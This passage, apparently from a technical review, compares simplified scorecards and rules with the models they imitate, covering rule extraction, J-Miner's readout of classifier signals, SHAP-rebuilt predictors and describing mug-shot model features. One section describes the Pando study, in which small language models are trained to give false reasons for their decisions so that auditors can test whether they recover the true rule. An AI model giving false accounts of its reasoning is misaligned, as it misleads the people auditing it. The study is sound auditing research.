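Comparing the directional rule with the tally shows most clearly how much is lost by using yes-or-no values, since both ignore the weights and use the same inputs. PR-AUC fell from 0.642 to 0.300 on the loans, from 0.639 to 0.291 on e-commerce fraud, and from 0.621 to almost zero on card fraud. The loss was modest only on the credit-card data.

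The loss on the loan card may have been so large because of its two most heavily weighted inputs. Total interest received has an exponent of 1.92 and total payment has −1.77, so the equation rates a loan roughly by the ratio of interest to payment. Payments include interest, so a loan that is high on one is usually high on the other. Two such loans can have very different ratios, but the scorecard gives both 5 points for the interest and none for the payment.

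The researchers attribute the failure on card fraud to the inputs, which are anonymous mixtures of the original variables and have no natural cut-points. But splitting the inputs at their medians could by itself explain much of the failure. Rare cases tend to lie at the extremes, and a median split groups them with half of all other cases. Suppose every fraudulent payment meets three conditions, and half of legitimate payments also meet each condition, independently of the others. One legitimate payment in eight meets all three. Because fraud is rare, only about 1.3 percent of the payments that meet all three are fraudulent.

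Points didn't reliably help once the values were reduced to yes or no. On the credit-card data, the scorecard did worse than the tally, 0.303 against 0.334. The points come from exponents that suited exact values, which may not be good weights for yes-or-no conditions.

### Predicting agreement before building the rule

For the directional rule, Lumadjeng and her co-authors can estimate agreement with the full equation as soon as they have fitted it. Let β be the list of exponents and d the list of their signs, with 0 for each dropped input. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances of the logged inputs. The correlation between the two log scores is then

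ρ = βᵀΣd / ( √(βᵀΣβ) × √(dᵀΣd) )

If no inputs are dropped, and the logged inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, this simplifies to

ρ = (sum of |β|) / ( √(sum of β²) × √(number of inputs) )

For the applicant example, that is 2.7 / (1.71 × 1.73), or 0.91. Exponents of equal size would give a correlation of 1, and the more unequal they are, the lower it falls. A result published by Richard Greiner in 1909 converts the correlation into Kendall's tau:

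τ = (2 / π) × arcsin(ρ)

A correlation of 0.91 converts to a tau of 0.73 if the variables follow an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal.

The prediction worked well on three datasets, missing the observed tau-b by 0.017 on average and by at most 0.039 across 15 fitted equations. It remained accurate even when tau-b varied widely between fits. On the loans, the observed tau-b had a standard deviation of 0.248 over the five splits, so how well the directional rule imitates the equation can depend heavily on which loans are sampled.

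On e-commerce fraud, the average miss was 0.236. The main inputs count how many accounts share an internet address or a device. These counts are small, so many records have identical values. In one fit, the correlation was 0.973, which converts to a tau of 0.85, but the observed tau-b was 0.440.

Ties can do this. Suppose the full equation gives four accounts scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 5, and a simpler rule gives them 1, 1, 1 and 5. The correlation is almost exactly 1. But the equation orders all six pairs of accounts, while the rule orders three and ties the other three, so tau-b is 3 / √(6 × 3), or 0.71. The correlation formula still holds in such data, but the conversion fails because tiny differences in score barely affect a correlation, while tau-b counts every pair.

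### Why accuracy can hold while agreement falls

On the credit-card data, the directional rule had a PR-AUC as high as the full equation's but a tau-b of only 0.744. This is possible because PR-AUC depends only on where defaulters rank relative to other customers. Swapping two customers who both repay, or two who both default, doesn't change it. With a default rate of 22.1 percent, only 34 percent of pairs contain one customer of each kind, and tau-b also counts the other 66 percent.

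The gap is wider when positive cases are rarer. On card fraud, pruning lowered PR-AUC by 0.002, but tau-b was 0.698, so about 15 percent of pairs changed order, ignoring ties. In that dataset, 99.7 percent of pairs consist of two payments with the same outcome, nearly always both legitimate.

These changes still matter to the people affected, because they can switch which of two customers passes a lender's cut-off, even though both would have repaid.

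### What 36 readers preferred

Lumadjeng and her co-authors showed 36 people the four shorter forms for the loans and e-commerce fraud, without telling them how well each form predicted. The participants rated how easy each form was to understand and chose one for practical use. They also answered questions about how a stated condition affected the prediction, and 92 to 100 percent of the answers were correct for every form. On both datasets, they rated the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally as easier to understand than the pruned equation.

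The preferences depended on profession:

| Preferred form | Finance and risk professionals (14) | AI and machine-learning researchers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

With so few people, these percentages are rough. Each finance respondent made two choices, so 57 percent is 16 choices out of 28.

The readers also saw a less complete version of the directional rule than the one the researchers tested. They read a one-sentence instruction to predict default when interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on through seven inputs. Like the printed scorecard and tally, it gave no cut-points. It also gave no instruction for a borrower who meets only five of the conditions. The tested rule multiplies and divides exact values, then compares the result with a threshold. A clerk given the medians could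 apply the scorecard or the tally, but would need the formula to apply the directional rule. The rule's high ratings for ease therefore apply to the sentence, not to the formula whose accuracy was tested.

### How far the results reach

The study starts from a single equation, which is already much simpler than most black boxes, and doesn't measure what was lost by using one. *ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), the paper that introduced the method, compared such equations with XGBoost. On the credit-card data, both were 81.7 percent accurate. On the loans, XGBoost was 99.51 percent accurate and the equation 99.22 percent, so the equation made about 60 percent more errors. Those equations could have up to three terms added together, and the loan data had about half as many columns, so a single-term equation may lose more.

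The researchers also fixed every cut-point at the median to isolate the effect of yes-or-no values. Lenders instead usually build their scorecards with a logistic regression on "weight of evidence" inputs, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). These inputs divide each characteristic into several ranges and give each range a value based on how repayers and defaulters are distributed across it. In a benchmark of 41 methods that the paper cites, combinations of many models still beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 hundredths of AUC. The scorecards in the August study suggest a much larger gap, although AUC and PR-AUC aren't directly comparable.

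### Scorecards fitted directly to data

A program can also choose the lines and points of a card together instead of deriving them from a finished equation. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present one called RiskSLIM. It searches for the whole-number points that minimize

average of log(1 + exp(−y × total)) + C × (number of lines)

where y is +1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, and C is a small penalty for each line. The first part is small when positive cases have high totals and negative cases have low ones. RiskSLIM also calculates how low this quantity could possibly go for any card of the permitted form. If the best possible card still predicts badly, its designers know that the restrictions are too tight and that searching longer won't help.

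Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with two common shortcuts that start from a logistic regression. One rescales the weights so that the largest is 5 and then rounds them, much as in the August study. The other gives every input one point, positive or negative. No card could have more than five lines. The table gives the AUC on unseen cases, with the number of lines in the final card in brackets.

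| Outcome | Rescaled and rounded | Equal points | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.813 (3) | 0.814 (5) | 0.854 (5) |
| Breast cancer | 0.846 (5) | 0.842 (5) | 0.843 (5) |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.951 (2) | 0.969 (5) | 0.989 (5) |
| Rearrest after prison | 0.692 (5) | 0.698 (5) | 0.699 (5) |
| Spam email | 0.875 (4) | 0.861 (5) | 0.928 (5) |
| New account after a sales call | 0.700 (3) | 0.715 (3) | 0.760 (5) |

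RiskSLIM did almost no better than the rounded card on breast cancer and rearrest, where the rounded card used all five lines. Some of RiskSLIM's advantage elsewhere came from having more lines. But the equal-points cards for income and spam also had five lines and still did much worse than RiskSLIM, so it helps to choose the inputs and points together.

The difference was greater for the predicted probabilities. On rearrest, the rounded card's predictions differed from the observed rates by 24.2 percentage points on average, and RiskSLIM's by 2.4. Lumadjeng and her co-authors avoided this problem by recalibrating each form on validation data, after which the average error was at most 1.6 points. But good calibration is weak evidence that a rule works. One of Ustun and Rudin's rounded cards for sales calls had lost every line and gave everyone the same risk of 11.9 percent. Its calibration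 error on the training data was only 0.6 points, but its AUC was 0.5.

RiskSLIM can be slow when there are many possible conditions. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a quicker method, which first finds good regressions with few inputs and then tries many ways of rounding their weights. In the paper's example, rounding weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 directly gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes three inputs. Multiplying the weights by 3.45 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which keeps all six. FasterRisk tries about 20 such multipliers for each regression. It rounds the weights one at a time, each time choosing the change that does least harm according to an approximation of the loss, and divides the total by the multiplier when calculating the risk. In tests on six datasets it had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM, usually in much less time.

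FasterRisk can also put several cut-points for one input on the same card. One of its breast cancer cards gives 1 point for an age of at least 45 and 3 more for an age of at least 60. Age therefore adds 0, 1 or 4 points, which keeps more of the original value than a single cut at the median.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, keep one input almost exact. Their five-line card for 150,000 borrowers gives 1 point for every tenth of the credit limit in use and 9 points for any past delinquency, with small adjustments for age, the number of credit lines and property loans. Someone of 40 with a past delinquency, 40 percent utilization, three credit lines and no property loan has 13 points and a predicted risk of 14 percent. Without the delinquency, the total is 4 and the risk 2.8 percent. The program chooses the points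 to maximize

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × p / (1 − p)) / (all cases)

averaged over several risk thresholds p. At a threshold of 10 percent, nine false alarms cancel out one correctly flagged default.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) shows most clearly how much a more flexible card loses against a black box. Its method adds one cut-point at a time, always where it most reduces the remaining error, and merges repeated cuts into one line. On data about home-equity credit lines, the method reached an AUC of 0.776, against 0.801 for XGBoost, which is 92 percent of XGBoost's improvement over guessing. An ordinary logistic regression did slightly better than the card, at 0.789. The method's cards are also long, averaging 17 rules for yes-or-no outcomes.

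These results suggest that much of the damage in the August study came from the medians rather than the scorecard format. Nobody has yet shown this by comparing an optimized card directly with the pruned equation on the same four datasets. All of these programs also fit their cards to real outcomes, not to the decisions of a model that a bank already uses.

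## Copying a trained model's verdicts into rules

A bank can describe a model it already uses by fitting rules to the model's verdicts. It runs the model on many cases, records each verdict, and fits a decision tree, rule list or scorecard to those verdicts as if they were the true labels. Researchers call this rule extraction. Because it needs no real outcomes, the bank can also run the model on invented applicants.

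### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN in the mid-1990s. The program turns a neural network's verdicts into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data because each question divides the remaining cases. With 303 patients, four yes-or-no questions leave about 19 patients per branch on average, too few to choose the next question reliably.

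TREPAN gets around this by generating cases. If a branch holds patients over 60 with high blood pressure, it creates more patients who meet both conditions, draws their other values at random from the distributions in the training data, and runs the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 real and generated cases to choose each question. A question can also involve a count, such as "does the patient meet at least two of these three conditions?"

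The program always extends the tree at the point with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at that point, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A point that 20 percent of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.90, has a value of 0.020. It takes priority over one that 5 percent reach with a fidelity of 0.70, which has a value of 0.015. In the experiments, growth stopped at 15 questions at most.

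The table gives percentages of unseen cases. Promoters are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of tree fitted to true labels | Accuracy of extracted tree | Fidelity of extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
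| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees predicted the true labels better than ordinary trees fitted to those labels, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. The extracted trees also had fewer questions. On protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree had 10 questions and the ordinary tree had 155, though some of the 10 involved counting how many of several conditions were met.

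These figures also show how many of the network's errors each tree repeated. With two possible verdicts, the share of cases that both get wrong is

(network's error rate + tree's error rate − disagreement rate) / 2

For heart disease, the tree and the network were both wrong in (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9 percent of cases, so the tree repeated about 90 percent of the network's errors. For promoters, both were wrong in 3.75 percent of cases, which is only about 40 percent of the network's errors. Although the promoter tree predicts fairly well, it is a poor guide to where the network fails.

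### Why verdicts can be easier to fit than outcomes

Rules copied from a model can predict better than rules fitted to actual outcomes. Suppose five past borrowers reach the same branch of a decision tree, and each had a 30 percent risk of default. There is a 16 percent chance that three or more of them defaulted, and a program that fits the tree to outcomes would then label the branch "default". A model that has learned the true risk from the rest of the data predicts "repay" for all five, so a program that copies the model labels the branch correctly. If the model's risk estimate is wrong, the program copies that mistake.

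A trained network can also label extra cases for training a decision tree. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, note that the lower parts of a tree tend to fit noise because so few training cases reach them. If there is plenty of unlabelled data, the network's labels can make the tree's training set much larger.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, works out how many cases copying requires. If rules of the permitted form can match the model as closely as anyone likes, the number grows in proportion to

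log(1/δ) / ε

where ε is the tolerated rate of disagreement and δ is the tolerated chance of ending up with a worse copy than that. Halving the tolerated disagreement doubles the number of cases. The number does not depend on how many rules there are to choose from, even when there are too many for a program to learn the right one from labelled cases alone.

Short scorecards rarely meet that condition because they usually can't match a complex model closely. Finding the best imperfect copy can take far more cases, and for some kinds of rules no finite number is enough. The result also doesn't limit how long the computation might take.

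In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether copying helps. Their program keeps 100 candidate sets of if-then rules and recombines and alters the best ones over 200 generations. One version picks the candidates that best match patients' recorded diagnoses, and the other picks those that best match the verdicts of a small neural network trained on the same diagnoses. The data covered breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The researchers trained on patients with typical measurements and tested on other typical patients and on patients with extreme measurements. They drew the line between typical and extreme in three places for each disease, which gives nine comparisons for each group of test patients.

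Copying the network produced more accurate rules in seven of the nine comparisons on typical patients and eight of the nine on extreme ones. The average gains were small, at 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Kodavanti and her co-authors suggest that the network smooths out noise in the diagnoses.

Those rule sets were far too long to check by hand, averaging between 39 and 197 conditions when they copied the network. Penalizing length cut that to between 1.5 and 13.9 conditions, with little change in accuracy. But with the penalty, copying came out ahead in only four of the nine comparisons in each group. Short rules have little room to fit noise, which may be why the network's smoothing no longer helped. This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect copying to improve the predictions of rules short enough for a person to check.

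The study doesn't report fidelity, but its accuracy figures show that fidelity was sometimes limited. In one breast cancer test on extreme patients, the network was right 75.9 percent of the time and the extracted rules 90.9 percent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15 percent of those patients. A doctor might welcome the more accurate rules, but someone using them to audit the network would overestimate its accuracy.

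The choice of cases also matters. When the researchers replaced the real patients with random combinations of values, accuracy on typical patients fell by 3.8 points on average. Many random combinations never occur in real patients, so training had not corrected the network's verdicts on them. TREPAN's invented cases have this problem to a lesser degree, since each value is realistic but the combination may not be.

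### Reading signals inside a language model

Text has no ready-made columns for a tree or scorecard to use, so one option is to take the inputs for the rules from inside the model. Boix-Adserà proves that this can make extraction much faster in a special case that most networks do not fit. If a network has in effect learned a small decision tree, and each step of that tree's logic equals a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, a program can recover the tree efficiently.

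J-Miner, the program that Gao and colleagues applied to six text classifiers, looks for an approximate rule instead. It works in four steps:

1. As the classifier processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. A readout called the Jacobian lens converts each list into a score for every item in the model's vocabulary. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring items at each position in the later layers and pools them into one set of words for the whole text.
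2. It discards words that name the task or the verdict, such as "spam", and words that are active in fewer than 3 percent of texts.
3. It ranks the remaining words by how differently they behave in texts with different verdicts: gap = |share of positive texts where the word is active − share of negative texts where it is active|.
4. It takes the top words as yes-or-no variables and fits a logistic regression to the classifier's verdicts.

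"Positive" and "negative" in the third step refer to the classifier's verdicts, not the true labels. Suppose "click" is active in 80 percent of the messages classified as spam and 10 percent of the others, a gap of 0.7. A rule that marks a message as spam whenever "click" is active matches 80 percent of the spam verdicts and 90 percent of the rest, an average of 85 percent. In general the average is (1 + gap) / 2, so the ranking puts the best single variable first.

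The table gives the percentage of the classifier's verdicts that the rules matched on unseen texts. For comparison, the last column gives the percentage for rules built the same way from 16 words that occur in the texts.

| Task | Always the commonest verdict | 1 variable | 16 variables | 64 variables | 16 words in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 92.3 |
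| Sentiment | 56.2 | 69.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 62.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 78.7 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 76.0 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 69.8 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 61.0 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 66.3 |

Using one variable matched 76.7 percent of the model's verdicts on average, and using 16 matched 88.8 percent. Gao and colleagues also tried formulas that join at most five conditions with "and" and "or". These matched 86.0 percent on average, so a rule that fits on one line can reproduce most of the model's verdicts.

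Sarcasm was the exception. One variable barely improved on always giving the same answer, and 16 variables achieved less than half of the possible improvement over that baseline. The classifier identified sarcasm correctly 88.8 percent of the time, so it was evidently using something the 16 variables missed. Even with 64 variables, more than one in six verdicts didn't match the classifier's. Sarcasm often depends on how the parts of a sentence clash, which may be hard to capture by adding up separate signals.

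These classifiers were small, with 0.8 billion adjustable numbers each. The researchers repeated the experiment on four of the tasks with larger models from the same family. Average fidelity with 16 variables was 89.9 percent for the original size, 89.3 percent for the 2-billion version and 87.7 percent for the 4-billion version. The decline is slight, but all three sizes are far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots.

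### The fewest variables for a tolerated error

An auditor who can accept some disagreement would like the shortest rule that stays within that limit. Gao and colleagues define the minimum budget as

K(δ) = the fewest variables with which some rule disagrees with the classifier on at most a share δ of texts

Finding this number is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof uses the set cover problem, which can be pictured as a city building as few fire stations as possible while keeping every district within reach of one. Each district represents a text that the classifier flags, and each possible station represents a variable that is active in the texts for the districts it can reach. The proof then adds one unflagged text in which no variable is active. A perfect rule must include at least one active variable from every flagged text, because otherwise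 it could not tell that text from the unflagged one. The shortest perfect rule therefore has as many variables as the city needs stations, so a fast way to find the rule would also solve set cover quickly.

Searching every combination is impractical for large sets of words, because 1,000 candidate words form about 500,000 pairs but about 4 × 10³⁴ sets of 16. The researchers searched all the pairs. The best pairs matched 82.1 percent of verdicts on unseen texts, compared with 81.1 percent for the two top-ranked words, so relying on the ranking lost little at that size. With a tolerance of 10 percent on the texts used to build the rules, they established that spam needs one variable, toxicity two and formality three. The other tasks need at least three.

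Nobody knows how close the 16-variable rules come to the best possible ones. J-Miner ranks each word separately, so it can pick several that carry nearly the same information.

### When the classifier is wrong

An auditor particularly wants to know about a classifier's mistakes. The classifier's verdict differed from the reference label on 281 of the test texts. The 16-variable rules repeated the classifier's verdict on 186 of these, or 66.2 percent. On the other 95 the rules gave the correct label, so an auditor who relied on the rules would have expected the classifier to get those texts right. The published counts imply that the rules matched the classifier's verdict on about 90 percent of the texts it got right.

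A rule can score well on overall fidelity by being good at the task, but that doesn't help it repeat the classifier's errors. Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but refitted the weights to the true labels. The new rules still repeated 179 of the classifier's 281 errors, seven fewer than the rules fitted to its verdicts. Most of the match therefore came from the variables, which carry some of the classifier's own misreadings, and very little came from fitting the weights to its verdicts. Rules built from words in the text repeated 143 errors, about as many as coin tosses would.

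On sarcasm detection, the rules reproduced 37 of the classifier's 67 errors. An auditor reading the rules would learn almost nothing about when the classifier mistakes a sarcastic headline for a serious one, or the reverse.

### Signals that a reader cannot see

The scorecards are less readable than they look. Every line has an English word and a weight, but a variable called "worse" is usually active in texts that don't contain the word. On average, the printed word appeared in only 9.8 percent of the cases where its variable was active.

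For example, the classifier gave a negative verdict to the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The variables "bad" and "worse" were active and counted against the film. The variable "amazing" was also active and counted in the film's favour, because the readout picked it up at the word "soooo". A person can see that the text contains "bad", but can't tell from the text alone whether "amazing" should count as present. The researchers also tried treating the names as ordinary words, counting a variable only if its word also appeared in the text. Even with refitted weights, average fidelity fell from 88.8 to 63.3 percent. On toxicity it fell to 45.8 percent, which is lower than always giving the same answer would score.

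An auditor would have to run the classifier and its readout to check a line of this scorecard. That can confirm that the signal was present, but it doesn't make the line a criterion that a person could apply on their own.

The signals have some connection with what drives the verdict. In each text, the researchers found the active variable with the greatest effect on the rule's total and deleted the words where the readout had detected it. The classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted in about 61 percent of texts, compared with 48 percent when they deleted the same number of random words. The average difference is modest. In one toxic comment, the readout detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless", and deleting them reversed the verdict. But deleting words changes several variables at once, so the test can't establish that any one of them caused the verdict.

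### Recovering a rule that someone planted

Researchers don't know the true logic of these classifiers, so they can compare only verdicts. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small language models, each to follow a known, randomly generated decision tree. Each model takes ten facts about a case, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and outputs yes or no. Each tree uses one to four of these facts.

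The researchers also trained a third of the models to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third to give false reasons based on facts that the tree ignores, and a third to give no reasons. An auditing program then received ten random cases with the model's decisions. One language model wrote a rule from this evidence, and another applied the rule to 90 further cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that the rule predicted.

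| Evidence given to the auditing program | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and gradient-based scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

True reasons helped by almost nine points. The two-point drop with false reasons was within the margin of error, so they did little or no harm. The gradient-based scores come from relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each fact influences the model's answer. These scores helped by four to six points in this version and, unlike the reasons, did not depend on the model's honesty.

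Other methods of examining the model's internals gave no reliable benefit, including a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. Zhong and colleagues found that the relative's scores mostly reflected which fact the model was reading, not whether that fact affected the decision. This need not contradict the J-Miner results, because Gao and colleagues had between 1,194 and 2,400 texts per task to find useful signals in, while the auditing program in Pando had ten cases.

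Longer rules were much harder to recover. For models with no trained reasons, the program predicted 94.4 percent of decisions from ten examples when the tree used one fact, but only 57.2 percent when it used four. Relevance patching raised that to only 60.8 percent, which is not far above guessing because the two answers were roughly balanced. The scores helped the program identify the right facts, but a tree with four facts can have up to 15 questions, each with its own cut-point, and ten examples are too few to determine those cut-points.

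An auditor who can query a model freely could use far more than ten cases. TREPAN used at least 1,000 for each question, and choosing informative cases should work better than drawing them at random. Accuracy in Pando improved with more examples, up to 50, the most the researchers tried. But the planted rules were short and used clearly labelled facts, and real models may not follow rules like that.

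### Turning explanations into predictors

Many organizations already produce another kind of explanation, which lists how much each input contributed to a prediction. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a test for these explanations. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

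The researchers tested four explanation methods, including SHAP, a widely used one that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. The contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. For each input, the researchers sorted cases into 20 ranges and averaged the contributions within each range to get a curve. To predict a new case, they read the contribution of each input off its curve and added the contributions to the average prediction. For example, if the average risk is 20 percent, and heavy debt adds 15 points while an age of 40 subtracts 3, the rebuilt prediction is 32 percent. They fitted only the overall level to the model's predictions, so a good result must come from the explanation.

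The table shows how well several predictors ranked cases by their true outcomes, averaged over four kinds of black-box model and over datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model, with one curve per input, fitted to outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model fitted to outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME, another explanation method | 0.845 |

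The SHAP predictor kept 95 percent of the black box's improvement over guessing. It reproduced the black box's predictions less well, with an R² of about 0.80 across all 13 real datasets. To confirm that the curves mattered, the researchers shuffled the values along each one. R² dropped to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the average. Infidelity, an established measure of explanation quality, failed this check, rating the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 35 percent of the time.

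The rebuilt predictor mainly lacks interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. A missed payment may signal trouble for a borrower with no savings but mean little for one with plenty. But a sum of separate curves has to give the missed payment the same effect for both.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results support keeping an accurate black box and explaining it, rather than using a readable model from the start, as Rudin advises. The black box ranks cases slightly better than the additive model, with an AUC 0.017 higher. But the additive model's curves are its entire logic, while the SHAP curves leave out about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. A lender that cares mostly about accuracy could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it is worse for an applicant who wants to dispute a score, because the part the curves leave out may have decided the case.

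The test also doesn't account for length. One of the datasets, on spam email, has 57 inputs, so its SHAP predictor consists of 57 curves, and the predictor's score doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow them.

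## Putting words to what the model responds to

The SHAP curves have labels because table columns already have names. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing to a reader, so rules for judging photographs or texts need new criteria that someone has to put into words. J-Miner took its words from the classifier's vocabulary, but the word it printed was usually absent from the text. Two other research teams asked people or a language model to describe what a model responds to, then tested the descriptions on new cases.

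### Predicting judges' decisions from mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how judges decide whom to jail before trial. They used data on 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges detained a little under a quarter of defendants. They trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the mug shot alone, without the charge or the criminal record.

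On defendants it had not trained on, the network had an AUC of 0.625. A model that also used the charge, record, age and gender reached 0.780, so the face alone supplied 45 percent of that model's improvement over guessing. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The jailing rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points. These results are about how judges behave and don't imply that a face reveals who will commit a crime.

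Familiar features of a face explained only part of the variation in the network's predictions. Gender accounted for 19.5 percent. The figure rose to 22.3 percent when the researchers added age, race, skin tone, ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and people's guesses about whom the judge would jail.

### Morphing faces until people can name the difference

One common way to explain an image model is to highlight the pixels that matter most. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that estimates age, and almost the whole face lit up, because age shows nearly everywhere. A highlighted cheek also doesn't tell anyone how the cheek would have to change to alter the prediction. The researchers therefore altered the faces themselves:

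1. They trained a second network to generate realistic synthetic mug shots.
2. Starting from a synthetic face, a program made hundreds of small changes that pushed the predicted risk of detention up or down. The second network kept each result looking like a real face. In one example, the two versions of a man's face had predicted risks of 13 and 41 percent.
3. A group of 54 paid subjects looked at 50 such pairs each. They guessed which face had the higher predicted risk and learned the right answer after every guess.
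4. The subjects described the difference in their own words, and three assistants sorted the descriptions into categories.
5. Another 343 people rated real mug shots for the quality that the subjects had named, on a nine-point scale.

The subjects started close to chance but were right 67 percent of the time after 30 pairs. With pairs of real mug shots, people were right only 51.4 percent of the time even after practice, since two real faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention. Nearly 40 percent of the subjects described how well-groomed the person looked.

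Ludwig and Mullainathan asked subjects to look for the pattern instead of doing it themselves, because researchers may find whatever they are inclined to find in such images, and agreement among strangers is better evidence. The procedure had also worked in a trial where the answer was known. When the morphs changed only the predicted age, subjects picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

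Grooming had dominated the first pairs, so to find a second feature, the researchers matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and a similar skin tone. They then trained a new network on these matched cases. The network could no longer use grooming to tell the two groups apart, so the new morphs differed mostly in other ways. About 22 percent of the new descriptions mentioned a wider or fuller face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced.

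### How much of the network the words capture

The final ratings show how much of the variation in the original network's predictions each description explains.

| Named features | R² with the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 0.0247 |
| Heavy-faced | 0.0384 |
| Both | 0.0603 |
| Gender | 0.1954 |
| Gender and both new features | 0.2579 |
| All previously known features | 0.2228 |
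| All previously known features and both new ones | 0.2727 |

The two discoveries raise the share of variation explained from about 22 to 27 percent, which leaves nearly three-quarters unexplained. Gender, grooming and a heavy face explain 25.8 percent by themselves, and all the other features on the list add only 1.5 points.

The same features predict the judges' decisions much better than they predict the network's output. Together they have an AUC of 0.601, against 0.625 for the network, so they achieve 81 percent of the network's improvement over guessing. The comparison slightly favours the named features, because the researchers fitted the features' weights on the same cases. Even so, using the features in place of the network loses fairly little when predicting judges, but it loses most of the information about what the network would output for a particular face.

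### What the other 73 percent could be

Some of the gap may come from noisy ratings. When two people rated the same mug shot for grooming, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.14. The study used averages, however, with about 10.8 ratings for each photograph in the test set. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings when single ratings have a correlation of r:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

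With n = 10.8 and r = 0.14, the reliability is 0.64. Dividing the measured R² of 0.0247 by 0.64 gives about 0.039, an estimate of the R² with perfectly reliable ratings. If the ratings of heavy faces are equally noisy, removing the noise from both sets of ratings would raise the total from 27 percent to roughly 30. Disagreement between raters therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

Errors in the network probably explain more. Its predictions reflect chance patterns in the training data as well as real patterns in how judges respond to faces. After accounting for all the named features, a defendant whose predicted risk of jail was 10 percentage points higher was only 5.8 points more likely to be jailed. If the network's errors are random, about 40 percent of the unnamed variation is error. The rest helps predict judges' decisions, since adding the network's prediction to the named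 features raises the R² from 0.022 to 0.039.

But an auditor of the network can't dismiss those errors. If a lender or a court used such a model, its accidental patterns would affect people as much as its real ones. The accidental patterns may also be the hardest to name, since an accident of training need not correspond to anything people have a word for.

Interactions between features may also account for some of the unexplained part. An untidy beard might raise the predicted risk for a young man but hardly matter for an old one. The regressions in the table give each feature the same effect for everyone, so they would leave any such dependence unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan found similar results when they allowed known features to have nonlinear effects, but a separate curve for each feature still doesn't capture interactions.

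There may also be many more features. The two new ones each added about 2.5 points to the total. At that rate, it would take another 29 to account for the rest, and a rule with more than 30 criteria about someone's face would be tedious to apply. Each round also needs new morphs, new subjects and several hundred raters. Matching gets harder too, because every detained defendant needs a released counterpart who matches on all the features found so far. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open how many rounds are feasible. They also point out that the procedure can't produce a concept that people don't yet have.

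### Naming what people prefer in chatbot answers

Movva and colleagues replaced the human subjects with language models. They analysed seven datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers to a prompt. An existing model first converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that summarize its content. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's captures how the two differ, but in a form people can't read.

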